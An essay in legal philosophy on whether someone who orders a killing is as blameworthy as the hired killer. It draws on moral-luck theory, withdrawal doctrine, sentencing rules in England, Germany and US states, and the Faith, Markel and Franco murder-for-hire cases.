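The best-known statement of this problem is the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "Moral Luck" (1979). We tend to think people are to blame only for what they can control, yet we also blame them for things that depend heavily on luck, such as how their actions turn out, what situations they face and what characters they have. Nagel called this moral luck. He didn't think we could get rid of it by ignoring everything outside a person's control, because there might then be almost nothing left to judge.

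In *Moral Luck*, Friedman imagines two assassins, one who hits his target and one who misses. Most of us think worse of the first, but, as Friedman observes, "Being a bad shot is not a moral virtue." Likewise, a planner deserves no moral credit if his plot fails because he happened to sit down next to a policeman.

The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan would consider Carol and Claire equally blameworthy. In their book *Crime and Culpability*, written with Stephen Morse, they argue that results should not affect blame or punishment. As Walen explains in a review, they think people control their choices but don't have the same control over what happens once they have released a risk. *Retributivism Refined* (Simons 2010) describes one of their examples, in which twenty people who want to join a gang each fire at a victim, knowing that only one rifle holds a live round but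 not which. It would be odd to care whose rifle it was when deciding how much each deserves to suffer. Simons criticizes much of the book but largely agrees with them about results.

On the other side, James Edwards and Andrew Simester argue that "those who try and those who succeed commit different wrongs" (quoted in Krebs 2024, *Withdrawal from Attempts?*). Carol has had her brother killed, while Claire has only tried to. Victor's children can hold their father's death against Carol. Claire's nephews still have their father, though they can be horrified by what she did.

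People who think results affect blame can also point out that luck affects choices. Carol might never have hired anyone if Ben had lived in another town. If we ignore luck completely, a woman who would have hired a hit man but never met one is as bad as Carol. Friedman raises a similar puzzle about a concentration camp guard, most of whose contemporaries would have taken the same job. Nobody he knows thinks they are all as guilty as the guard.

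Alexander and Ferzan can reply that Carol made a choice the other woman never made, whereas Claire made the same choice as Carol. They also ask why, if bad results make people more to blame, lucky good results don't make them less so. If Dan only wounded Victor, and the surgeons found a tumour in time to save his life, nobody would thank Carol. This argument is weaker than the one about the rifles, because the cure is a fluke. On Blomberg's principle, people are to blame for results that come about roughly as they intended, which covers Victor's death when Dan kills him but not the cure.

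Distinguishing the scope of blame from its degree settles much of this dispute. Carol is to blame for a death and Claire isn't, so Carol is to blame for more, but not necessarily to a higher degree. Collins and de Haan would probably disagree, because they think the size of the harm sets the range within which a person's degree of blame falls. Ordinary opinion is also against it. Cushman's participants considered the harm when assigning blame, and Robinson and Darley's gave helpers lighter sentences when the murder failed. But anyone who blames Carol to a higher degree should be able to name something she did worse than Claire, and the only difference in what they did was their choice of seat.

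### When does Carol lose control?

If results don't matter, something earlier must make Carol blameworthy. In *The Locus of Culpability*, Alexander, Ferzan and Morse (2012) hold that a person is culpable only for an act that releases an unjustifiable risk of harm that the person no longer completely controls. In one example Simons describes, a man creeps up on his victim with a loaded gun, takes aim, hears a police siren and runs away. Alexander, Ferzan and Morse would not convict him of any crime if he believed that the gun posed no risk until he pulled the trigger.

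On Alexander and Ferzan's view, Carol releases some risk once she has paid Dan and given him his instructions, even if she might still be able to call him off. They require control "through exercise of reason and will alone", and she lacks it because Dan might switch off his phone, strike a day early or ignore her. They hold that a man who carries a loaded gun, knowing he might drop it, is already culpable for a small risk, and Carol is in a similar position.

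Suppose Carol thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Dan will kill Victor if she does nothing more, and a 10 per cent chance that she would fail if she tried to stop him. When she pays him in March, the risk she can't take back is 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent in April, when she lets her last chance to ring him go by. On these figures, she is slightly culpable in March and far more culpable in April.

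This seems wrong. Carol's worst act against Victor was paying a man in March to kill him. If she falls asleep in April before her last chance to ring, she never knowingly lets that chance pass, so under the theory she seems to be blameworthy for little more than the small risk she took by paying. She might have known in March that she could fall asleep, which would make the risk she knowingly took a little larger, but surely falling asleep can't remove most of her blame. Simons adds that people who are bent on harming someone often form no precise beliefs about risk. Carol may never have asked herself whether she could reach Dan.

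Under the theory, Carol also becomes culpable before Dan does. If the police arrest them the day before the shooting, she is already culpable because she has put Victor's life partly beyond her control. Dan has taken the fee, bought the gun and followed Victor home, but he is not yet culpable because he can still decide not to shoot. Simons calls the claim that only the last act counts "precariously proximate to the precipice of the preposterous". He asks whether a terrorist should go unpunished because he is confident that his bomb can't explode until he presses a switch.

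Alexander and Ferzan answer that intentions are often conditional, and that it is hard to know what risks a person thinks he is running or why. This is a good reason not to punish Carol for her private plans in February, but a less convincing reason not to punish Dan once he is lying on a roof with his finger on the trigger.

They would abolish solicitation as a separate crime and treat it as one way of recklessly increasing the risk that someone else will commit a crime. Existing laws punish the request itself, even if Carol is sure that she can cancel it. The existing approach accounts better for her blame, because she was trying to have Victor killed when she handed over the money, even though she could change her mind later.

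### Changing one's mind

Rook helped plan a contract killing but stayed away on the day, and somebody else killed the victim. In *Regina v Rook* (1993), the Court of Appeal held that he was still guilty of murder because his absence did not unequivocally communicate that he had withdrawn. The others might have thought he was ill or had overslept. He had already given his help, and he didn't need to be at the killing to be liable for it.

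Leaving quietly can sometimes be enough to avoid liability as an accomplice. Brookbanks (2016), in *The Defence of Withdrawal*, discusses an English example from 1672 in which three men ride out to commit a highway robbery. One turns off along another road and never rejoins the others, who rob someone later that day. He is not an accomplice to the robbery because, Brookbanks explains, any encouragement he had given no longer had any effect by then. But a killer can go on using a plan after the person who helped make it has left.

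According to Krebs, English courts seem to require an accomplice who wants to withdraw to do so voluntarily, though not necessarily out of remorse. The accomplice must also give clear notice in good time before the crime is complete, normally to the person who will commit it, or failing that to the police or the victim. The more someone has contributed, the more they must do to withdraw. In *Becerra and Cooper*, a burglar who had given his companion a knife shouted "Let's go!" and climbed out of a window when a tenant surprised them. The companion stabbed the tenant to death, and the court held that the man who fled had not withdrawn.

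The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar view in *R v Gauthier*, which Brookbanks describes. A woman said she had abandoned a pact with her husband, who then killed their three children and himself. The court held that she had to do more than tell him she was no longer willing. She could have hidden the medication he used, taken the children away or called the authorities.

Dan can sometimes drop out just by going home, but Carol has to change Dan's mind or stop him. She has given him a reason to kill, and her regret doesn't remove it. If she still owes him the fee, she can tell him that she won't pay. If she has paid in advance, he may finish the job to protect his reputation. If he won't listen, or she can't reach him, she has to warn Victor or go to the police, even though she will probably go to prison. Somebody who only planned the killing may have a similar problem, because Dan will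 still know Victor's daily route.

Judges have recognised that the person who started a crime has more to undo. In *Regina v Robinson* (2000), Lord Justice Otton said that a person can withdraw from a crime he has initiated only in exceptional circumstances. According to LCCSA's *R v Gary Ian Robinson* (2000), Robinson had begun a planned attack, which other members of his group then finished.

In another way, English law is more lenient towards the instigator than towards the killer. Krebs imagines a man who swings a baseball bat at his rival, meaning to kill him, and misses. Seeing the rival's fear, he drops the bat and walks away. He left the rival unharmed but is probably still guilty of attempted murder, because withdrawal is no defence to an attempt. In another of Krebs's examples, a man persuades a friend to commit a murder and gets him a gun, then changes his mind, rings the friend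 and drives over to plead with him, but arrives too late. He may still have done enough to avoid a murder conviction, even though the victim died.

Krebs thinks this contrast is hard to justify and would let some people who abandon an attempt avoid conviction too. The contrast is even harder to justify as a judgment of blame. If Carol does everything she can to stop Dan and fails, Victor still dies in the way she intended when she paid. She remains to blame for his death, though we should think better of her than if she had let the killing go ahead. Krebs mentions the possible compromise of treating withdrawal as a reason not to punish someone while still holding that they did wrong.

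If Carol stops Dan, she has saved Victor from a danger that she created. In many American states she would then have a defence even to solicitation. According to Lumen Learning, her change of mind must be voluntary and complete, and it must thwart the crime. German law also exempts instigators from punishment if they voluntarily give up the attempt to persuade someone and avert any danger that he will go ahead. If the hit man is really a policeman, as Claire's is, there is no killing to prevent, but under German law a voluntary and earnest effort to prevent one is enough. That seems fair. If Claire is to blame for hiring a man she wrongly believed was a killer, she should get some credit for trying to call him off.

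Yaffe would let a change of mind reduce the sentence for an attempt but never excuse the attempt altogether. Some lawyers reply that a person who backs out voluntarily was never firmly committed. That may be true of some instigators, but Carol could have been fully determined when she hired Dan in March and still be sincerely sorry by April. Her remorse shows that she has changed, and perhaps that she is no longer dangerous, but not that she didn't mean it in March. The state may still be wise to promise her a lighter sentence, or none, if that gives her a reason to try to stop the killing.

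## How have courts ranked those who order and those who kill?

If the police catch everyone involved in Victor's death, a court has to convict each of them and set their prison sentences according to their blame. Legislatures have given judges different rules for doing this, which reflect different views of what instigators and helpers do wrong.

### The same crime for everyone

In England, the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861 makes anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures a serious crime liable to the same punishment as the person who commits it. American federal law and most states have a similar rule. Carol, Dan, Ben and Sal could therefore all be guilty of murder, if Ben and Sal had the intention the law requires of a helper.

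The rule rests on the moral idea that everyone who knowingly joins in a killing is responsible for it, whoever fires. It also has a practical advantage, because if two men enter a house together to kill the owner and one of them shoots him, prosecutors may be able to convict both without proving who fired.

This works well for Carol, who wanted the death as much as Dan did, but less well for Sal, because it makes him a murderer too, and England's mandatory life sentence leaves a judge little room to allow for his smaller part.

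### A lower penalty for helpers

Under the German Criminal Code, an instigator faces the same penalty as the perpetrator, but the judge must use a lower sentencing range for someone who aids the crime. Murder carries life imprisonment, so Carol and Dan would both face life, while Ben and Sal would probably face three to fifteen years.

The reasoning is that Carol leads Dan to decide to kill, whereas Sal only makes the decision easier to carry out. German lawyers therefore hold that nobody can instigate a person who has already firmly decided to commit the crime. In *Already Resolved*, where Dan takes Carol's money but was going to kill Victor for another client anyway, she would be guilty at most of aiding him, by strengthening his resolve, or of attempted instigation. The causal theories of complicity led to much the same verdict.

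The German scheme fits Sal better than the English one, because he is to blame for Victor's death but less so than Carol. However, the fifteen-year ceiling applies no matter how much an aider helped. Robinson and Darley's American participants gave about thirty years, about twice the German maximum, to a man who lent his gun for a murder he approved of.

### Reserving death for the person who fires

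Some American states have treated the person who physically kills differently from everyone else involved, but only for the death penalty. In Virginia, which abolished capital punishment in 2021, prosecutors could normally seek death only for the person who did the killing, and accomplices faced life imprisonment at most. Maryland and New Jersey had similar rules before they abolished the death penalty.

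One reason for such a rule is that killing with one's own hands may seem the worst form of murder. Another is caution, since an execution is irreversible and accomplices vary so much in what they did. The US Supreme Court shared this second concern in *Enmund v. Florida* (1982), when it overturned the death sentence of a getaway driver who had neither killed anyone nor intended a killing.

All three states made an exception for murder for hire, so Carol could have faced execution along with Dan. The exception suggests that firing the gun isn't what makes a murderer worse, because it covers people like Carol, who was nowhere near the gun. Legislators probably wrote the general rule with people like the getaway driver in mind, and saw that the reasons for sparing him didn't apply to a client.

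Virginia used the exception against Teresa Lewis, who arranged for two men to shoot her husband and stepson in 2002 so that she could collect insurance money. The state executed her in 2010. Both gunmen received life sentences.

Oddly, under this exception, a woman who persuaded her lover to kill her husband out of devotion to her would have escaped the death penalty, but would have risked it if she paid him. Her intention and her influence over him might be the same in both cases, so the payment alone would have to account for the difference in punishment.

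### Why does payment make a murder worse?

Under England's Sentencing Act 2020, the usual starting point for an adult murderer's minimum term is fifteen years, but it is thirty for a murder done for gain. The judge then adjusts the term up or down. Gain includes both payment for the killing and an expected profit from the death, so the higher starting point applies to both Dan, who wants his fee, and Carol, who wants her inheritance.

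A client who pays for a killing out of hatred is harder to classify because she makes no money from the death, even though the killer did it for payment. The doubt may matter little in practice, because a judge can also use the thirty-year starting point for murders that are not among the statute's examples but are similarly serious.

Many American states with the death penalty treat "pecuniary gain" as an aggravating factor, a fact that counts in favour of a death sentence. The phrase most naturally describes the person who receives the money, so it may not cover the person who pays. Congress avoided this problem in federal cases by listing two factors, one for killing for gain and another for paying for a killing. Texas makes it capital murder either to kill for pay or to hire someone else to do it.

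| Rule | Dan, who kills for a fee | Carol, who pays and expects to inherit | A client who pays out of hatred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English starting point for murder for gain | Yes | Yes | Arguable, because the killer did it for payment |
| US federal factor for killing for gain | Yes | Yes | No |
| US federal factor for procuring by payment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Texas capital murder for remuneration | Yes | Yes | Yes |

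Both federal factors apply to Carol, and only one applies to Dan. Jurors are supposed to weigh the factors rather than count them, so this doesn't make her twice as blameworthy.

German law treats payment as a question of motive. Greed is one of the motives that can make an intentional killing murder, and German courts consider whether each participant had such a motive. If Dan killed for money, Carol could receive a lower penalty than his for hiring him purely out of pity for a dying brother, but not for hiring him out of greed or another base motive.

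One argument for treating payment as aggravating is that Dan valued a man's life at less than 20,000 pounds. This makes him worse than someone who kills from mercy, but it is less clear that he is worse than someone who kills a stranger as a favour to a friend. Cheung and colleagues suggested that ordinary people may even be more lenient towards the hired killer.

Paid killings are also usually planned, and someone who plans a killing has time to reconsider. Planning is relevant to blame, but an unpaid killer can plan just as carefully.

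A stronger reason for the heavy penalties is that paid killing is unusually dangerous. It lets people who would never dare to kill have someone killed, gives killers a reason to kill again, and leaves detectives looking for someone with no connection to the victim. This applies to clients as much as to hit men, because paid killing requires both. But this danger is mostly a reason to deter future killings, and it has little bearing on how much Carol and Dan are to blame for this one.

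### Three killings

The table gives the sentences in three recent cases. Those who said they were not guilty were convicted at trial.

| Person | Part in the crime | Plea | Sentence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jamie Faith, Texas** | | | | |
| Jennifer Faith | Instigator | Guilty | Life | June 2022 |
| Darrin Lopez | Killer | Not guilty | 62 years | Announced August 2023 |
| **Dan Markel, Florida** | | | | |
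| Luis Rivera | Drove the killer and provided the gun | Guilty of second-degree murder | 19 years | Plea in October 2016 |
| Sigfredo Garcia | Killer | Not guilty | Life | October 2019 |
| Katherine Magbanua | Go-between | Not guilty | Life | 2022 |
| Charlie Adelson | Instigator | Not guilty | Life plus two 30-year terms | December 2023 |
| Donna Adelson | Instigator | Not guilty | Life plus 30 years | October 2025 |
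| **Marielle Franco, Brazil** | | | | |
| Ronnie Lessa | Killer | Confessed under a deal | 78 years 9 months, capped by the deal | October 2024 |
| Élcio Queiroz | Drove the killer | Confessed under a deal | 59 years 8 months, capped by the deal | October 2024 |
| Domingos Brazão | Instigator | Denied it | 76 years 3 months | February 2026 |
| Chiquinho Brazão | Instigator | Denied it | 76 years 3 months | February 2026 |
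| Ronald Pereira | Tracked the victim | Denied it | 56 years | February 2026 |
| Rivaldo Barbosa | Police chief who obstructed the investigation | Denied it | 18 years, but acquitted of murder | February 2026 |
| Robson Calixto Fonseca | Member of the brothers' criminal organisation | Denied it | 9 years | February 2026 |

#### Jennifer Faith and Darrin Lopez

In October 2020 Darrin Lopez shot Jamie Faith seven times in Dallas while Faith was walking his dog with his wife, Jennifer, who was Lopez's girlfriend. *Jennifer Faith Sentence to Life for Murder for Hire in Husband’s Death* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas, 2022) describes how, before the murder, she wrote to Lopez from fake email accounts, posing as her husband and as a friend, to make him believe that her husband was abusing her. She also sent Lopez money and gifts. After the murder she paid off two credit cards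 she had given him with money the public had donated to support her.

Lopez said the victim's wife had deceived him into defending her. The Dallas County District Attorney's Office responds in *Dallas DA Secures Six-Decade Sentence in Darrin Lopez Murder Case* (2023) that he took no logical steps to confirm the abuse or get her to safety. Even if the abuse had been real, he would have had no right to drive from Tennessee and ambush her husband, so the lie could excuse him only in part.

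Courts read the federal murder-for-hire statute as requiring at least life imprisonment when the victim dies, so her sentence is not necessarily a finding that she was worse than Lopez, although the judge did call her "pure evil". She pleaded guilty to avoid the death penalty, according to FOX 4's *Dallas woman sentenced to life in prison for orchestrating husband's murder*.

Lopez stood trial in a Texas court, where murder carries a sentence of five years to life. He can seek parole after thirty years, while Faith is serving a federal life sentence without parole. But Lopez was already 51, and according to Law&Crime's *High school sweetheart sentenced for shooting girlfriend's husband in the head*, he will probably spend the rest of his life in prison too.

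#### The killing of Dan Markel

Markel, a law professor, was shot in his Tallahassee garage in July 2014, during a custody dispute with his former wife. Prosecutors said her mother, Donna Adelson, and her brother, Charlie, wanted the couple's two sons in South Florida. Charlie had his girlfriend, Katherine Magbanua, recruit Sigfredo Garcia, the father of her children, and Garcia brought in his childhood friend Luis Rivera.

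Rivera was the first to be convicted. According to the ABA Journal, prosecutors said he drove the car from Miami, provided the gun and knew the plan was to kill Markel. He later testified that Garcia had hired him and that Magbanua had paid them both when they got back, saying "It was all paid" (TaxProf Blog, 2022).

Florida requires life without parole for first-degree murder unless the sentence is death. Jurors convicted Garcia, Magbanua and the two Adelsons of that crime, so the judges could not have given any of them less. The four life sentences therefore don't show that anyone found the killer, the go-between and the instigators equally to blame.

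Garcia's jurors could have recommended death but refused. According to ABA Journal's *Jurors reject death penalty for accused triggerman in law prof's murder*, the prosecutor had stressed that the killing was for financial gain and that the two men had had time to change their minds. The decision shows how the jurors judged Garcia, but they were not comparing him with the Adelsons, whom no jury had yet tried.

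The Miami Herald quoted Donna Adelson complaining at her sentencing that prosecutors had claimed "this grandma, was the mastermind behind the murder". Her extra thirty years, and the extra sixty that Voice Media Group reported for Charlie, were for conspiracy and solicitation. Solicitation punishes the hiring itself, which also made each of them guilty of the murder, so the extra years don't mean there was a second killing or a worse motive.

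An appeal court upheld Magbanua's convictions (TaxProf Blog). The same court rejected all of Charlie Adelson's arguments, according to a July 2026 report, *Florida appeals court upholds Charlie Adelson's conviction in Dan Markel murder-for-hire case* (Wootson, 2026).

#### The killing of Marielle Franco

In March 2018 Ronnie Lessa, a former police officer, shot dead Marielle Franco, a Rio de Janeiro city councillor, and her driver, Anderson Gomes. Franco's aide, Fernanda Chaves, survived. A jury in Rio tried Lessa and his driver, Élcio Queiroz. The Supreme Federal Court separately tried the politicians Domingos and Chiquinho Brazão and three other men. MercoPress (2026) reports that the court's ruling was unanimous.

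Moraes (2026), the judge who led the second case, sets out the evidence in *Sétimos Emb.Decl. na Ação Penal 2.434*, his opinion rejecting a challenge by Domingos. Lessa testified that a friend known as Macalé brought him the offer and that he then met the brothers three times. The brothers saw Franco as an obstacle to illegal housing developments. They promised Lessa and Macalé land to develop instead of cash. Lessa estimated the profit from the two planned developments at 100 million reais, then worth more than 20 million dollars.

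Moraes calls the brothers indirect perpetrators, people who commit a crime through somebody else. This resembles Roxin's theory, though Lessa was a sought-after specialist rather than an interchangeable member of an organisation. Moraes also holds that in ordering Franco's death the brothers accepted the risk to the others in the car, and so are answerable for the death of Gomes, whom they had no reason to want dead.

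Lessa's formal sentence is two and a half years longer than the brothers'. This tiny difference has no practical effect, because Brazil limits time in prison to forty years, or thirty for crimes committed before 2020. The brothers' total also includes a sentence for running an armed criminal organisation, and Lessa's includes one for handling the stolen car.

Lessa's deal makes a much larger difference. DW (2024) reports that he will serve at most eighteen years in closed prison and two in a semi-open one. Queiroz will serve at most twelve in closed prison. The time they had already spent in custody counts, so Queiroz could leave in 2031 and Lessa could be free in 2039.

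The Supreme Federal Court distinguished between the other defendants by the evidence against each. According to the Buenos Aires Times (2026), Pereira received his 56 years for watching Franco and tracking her movements, while the judges acquitted Barbosa of homicide because there was too little direct evidence. They convicted him of corruption and obstruction instead.

The judges ordered the five men to pay the victims and their families seven million reais and made them jointly liable, whatever their share of the blame, so a family can pursue any of them for the money. Fonseca's prison sentence is less than an eighth of either brother's, but he could have to pay the whole sum if the others don't. Aquinas's rules on restitution also separate who has to pay from who is most to blame.

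On 13 July 2026 Moraes declared the convictions final and ordered the five men to begin their sentences. Crítica's *Caso Marielle* (2026) adds that he allowed Chiquinho to serve his sentence at home because of ill health, initially for 90 days.

### Why sentences are a poor measure of blame

Their parts in the murder alone don't explain why Rivera got nineteen years and Garcia got life, because Rivera also pleaded guilty and gave evidence. Similarly, Lessa fired the shots that killed two people, but he may leave prison long before Pereira, who tracked one of the victims.

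Prosecutors make these deals for the evidence a witness can give. Suppose they have a 95 per cent chance of convicting Dan without his help, but only a 30 per cent chance of convicting Carol. If his testimony would raise their chance of convicting her to 85 per cent, they may well offer him twenty years instead of life. None of these numbers reflects how much he is to blame for shooting Victor. Carol has less to offer prosecutors, because the police already have the man who fired.

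Telling the truth may count in a killer's favour, because it can spare a family years of uncertainty and may show remorse. But Lessa made his deal more than four years after his arrest, when he had much to gain from it. His cooperation shows, at most, what he was like in 2023, and does not lessen his blame for what he did in 2018.

A guilty plea, even without testimony, can lead to different sentences for two people who are equally to blame. In England, it can reduce a murderer's minimum term by up to a sixth, but by no more than five years. If Carol and Dan would each have received a minimum term of thirty years and only Dan pleads guilty at the first opportunity, he may receive twenty-five.

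Deals also create a risk of false accusations, since a killer who can name somebody important may get a better offer. Domingos Brazão's lawyers asked for recordings of police interviews with Lessa from before his deal, but the court refused. Moraes relied partly on other evidence that fitted Lessa's story. A valuation of the land matched what Lessa said he had been promised, and a witness confirmed that Lessa, Macalé and Chiquinho had visited her home. Lessa also said Domingos had passed on a condition from Barbosa about where the killing could begin, but the court did not convict Barbosa of murder.

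Instigators are harder to convict because they can stay away from the scene and leave few traces. Police arrested Lessa and Queiroz within a year of Franco's death, but did not arrest the Brazão brothers until 2024. Florida prosecutors charged Charlie Adelson almost eight years after Markel's murder. TaxProf Blog (2023) attributes the delay to the state attorney's strict view of how much proof he needed.

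Donna Adelson's lawyer argued that no witness connected her to the killing, but the jury convicted her of murder, as ABA Journal's *In 3 hours, jury finds Donna Adelson guilty of murder* reports. In other cases the evidence is never strong enough for a trial. An instigator who escapes for that reason receives no sentence, but may be as much to blame as one who gets life in prison. Comparing average sentences doesn't solve this problem, because the averages include only convicted instigators.

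Criminal records can distort the comparison too. A professional hit man is likely to have a longer record than his client, and a judge may give him more years because he seems more dangerous or has ignored earlier punishments. Neither reason makes him more to blame for this victim's death. Other considerations can outweigh a bad record, however. Rivera, a former gang leader, received the shortest sentence in the Markel case.

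The same sentence can also mean very different amounts of time in prison. Donna Adelson was 75 when the judge sentenced her, so she may spend fewer years in prison for ordering the murder than Rivera does for helping to carry it out.
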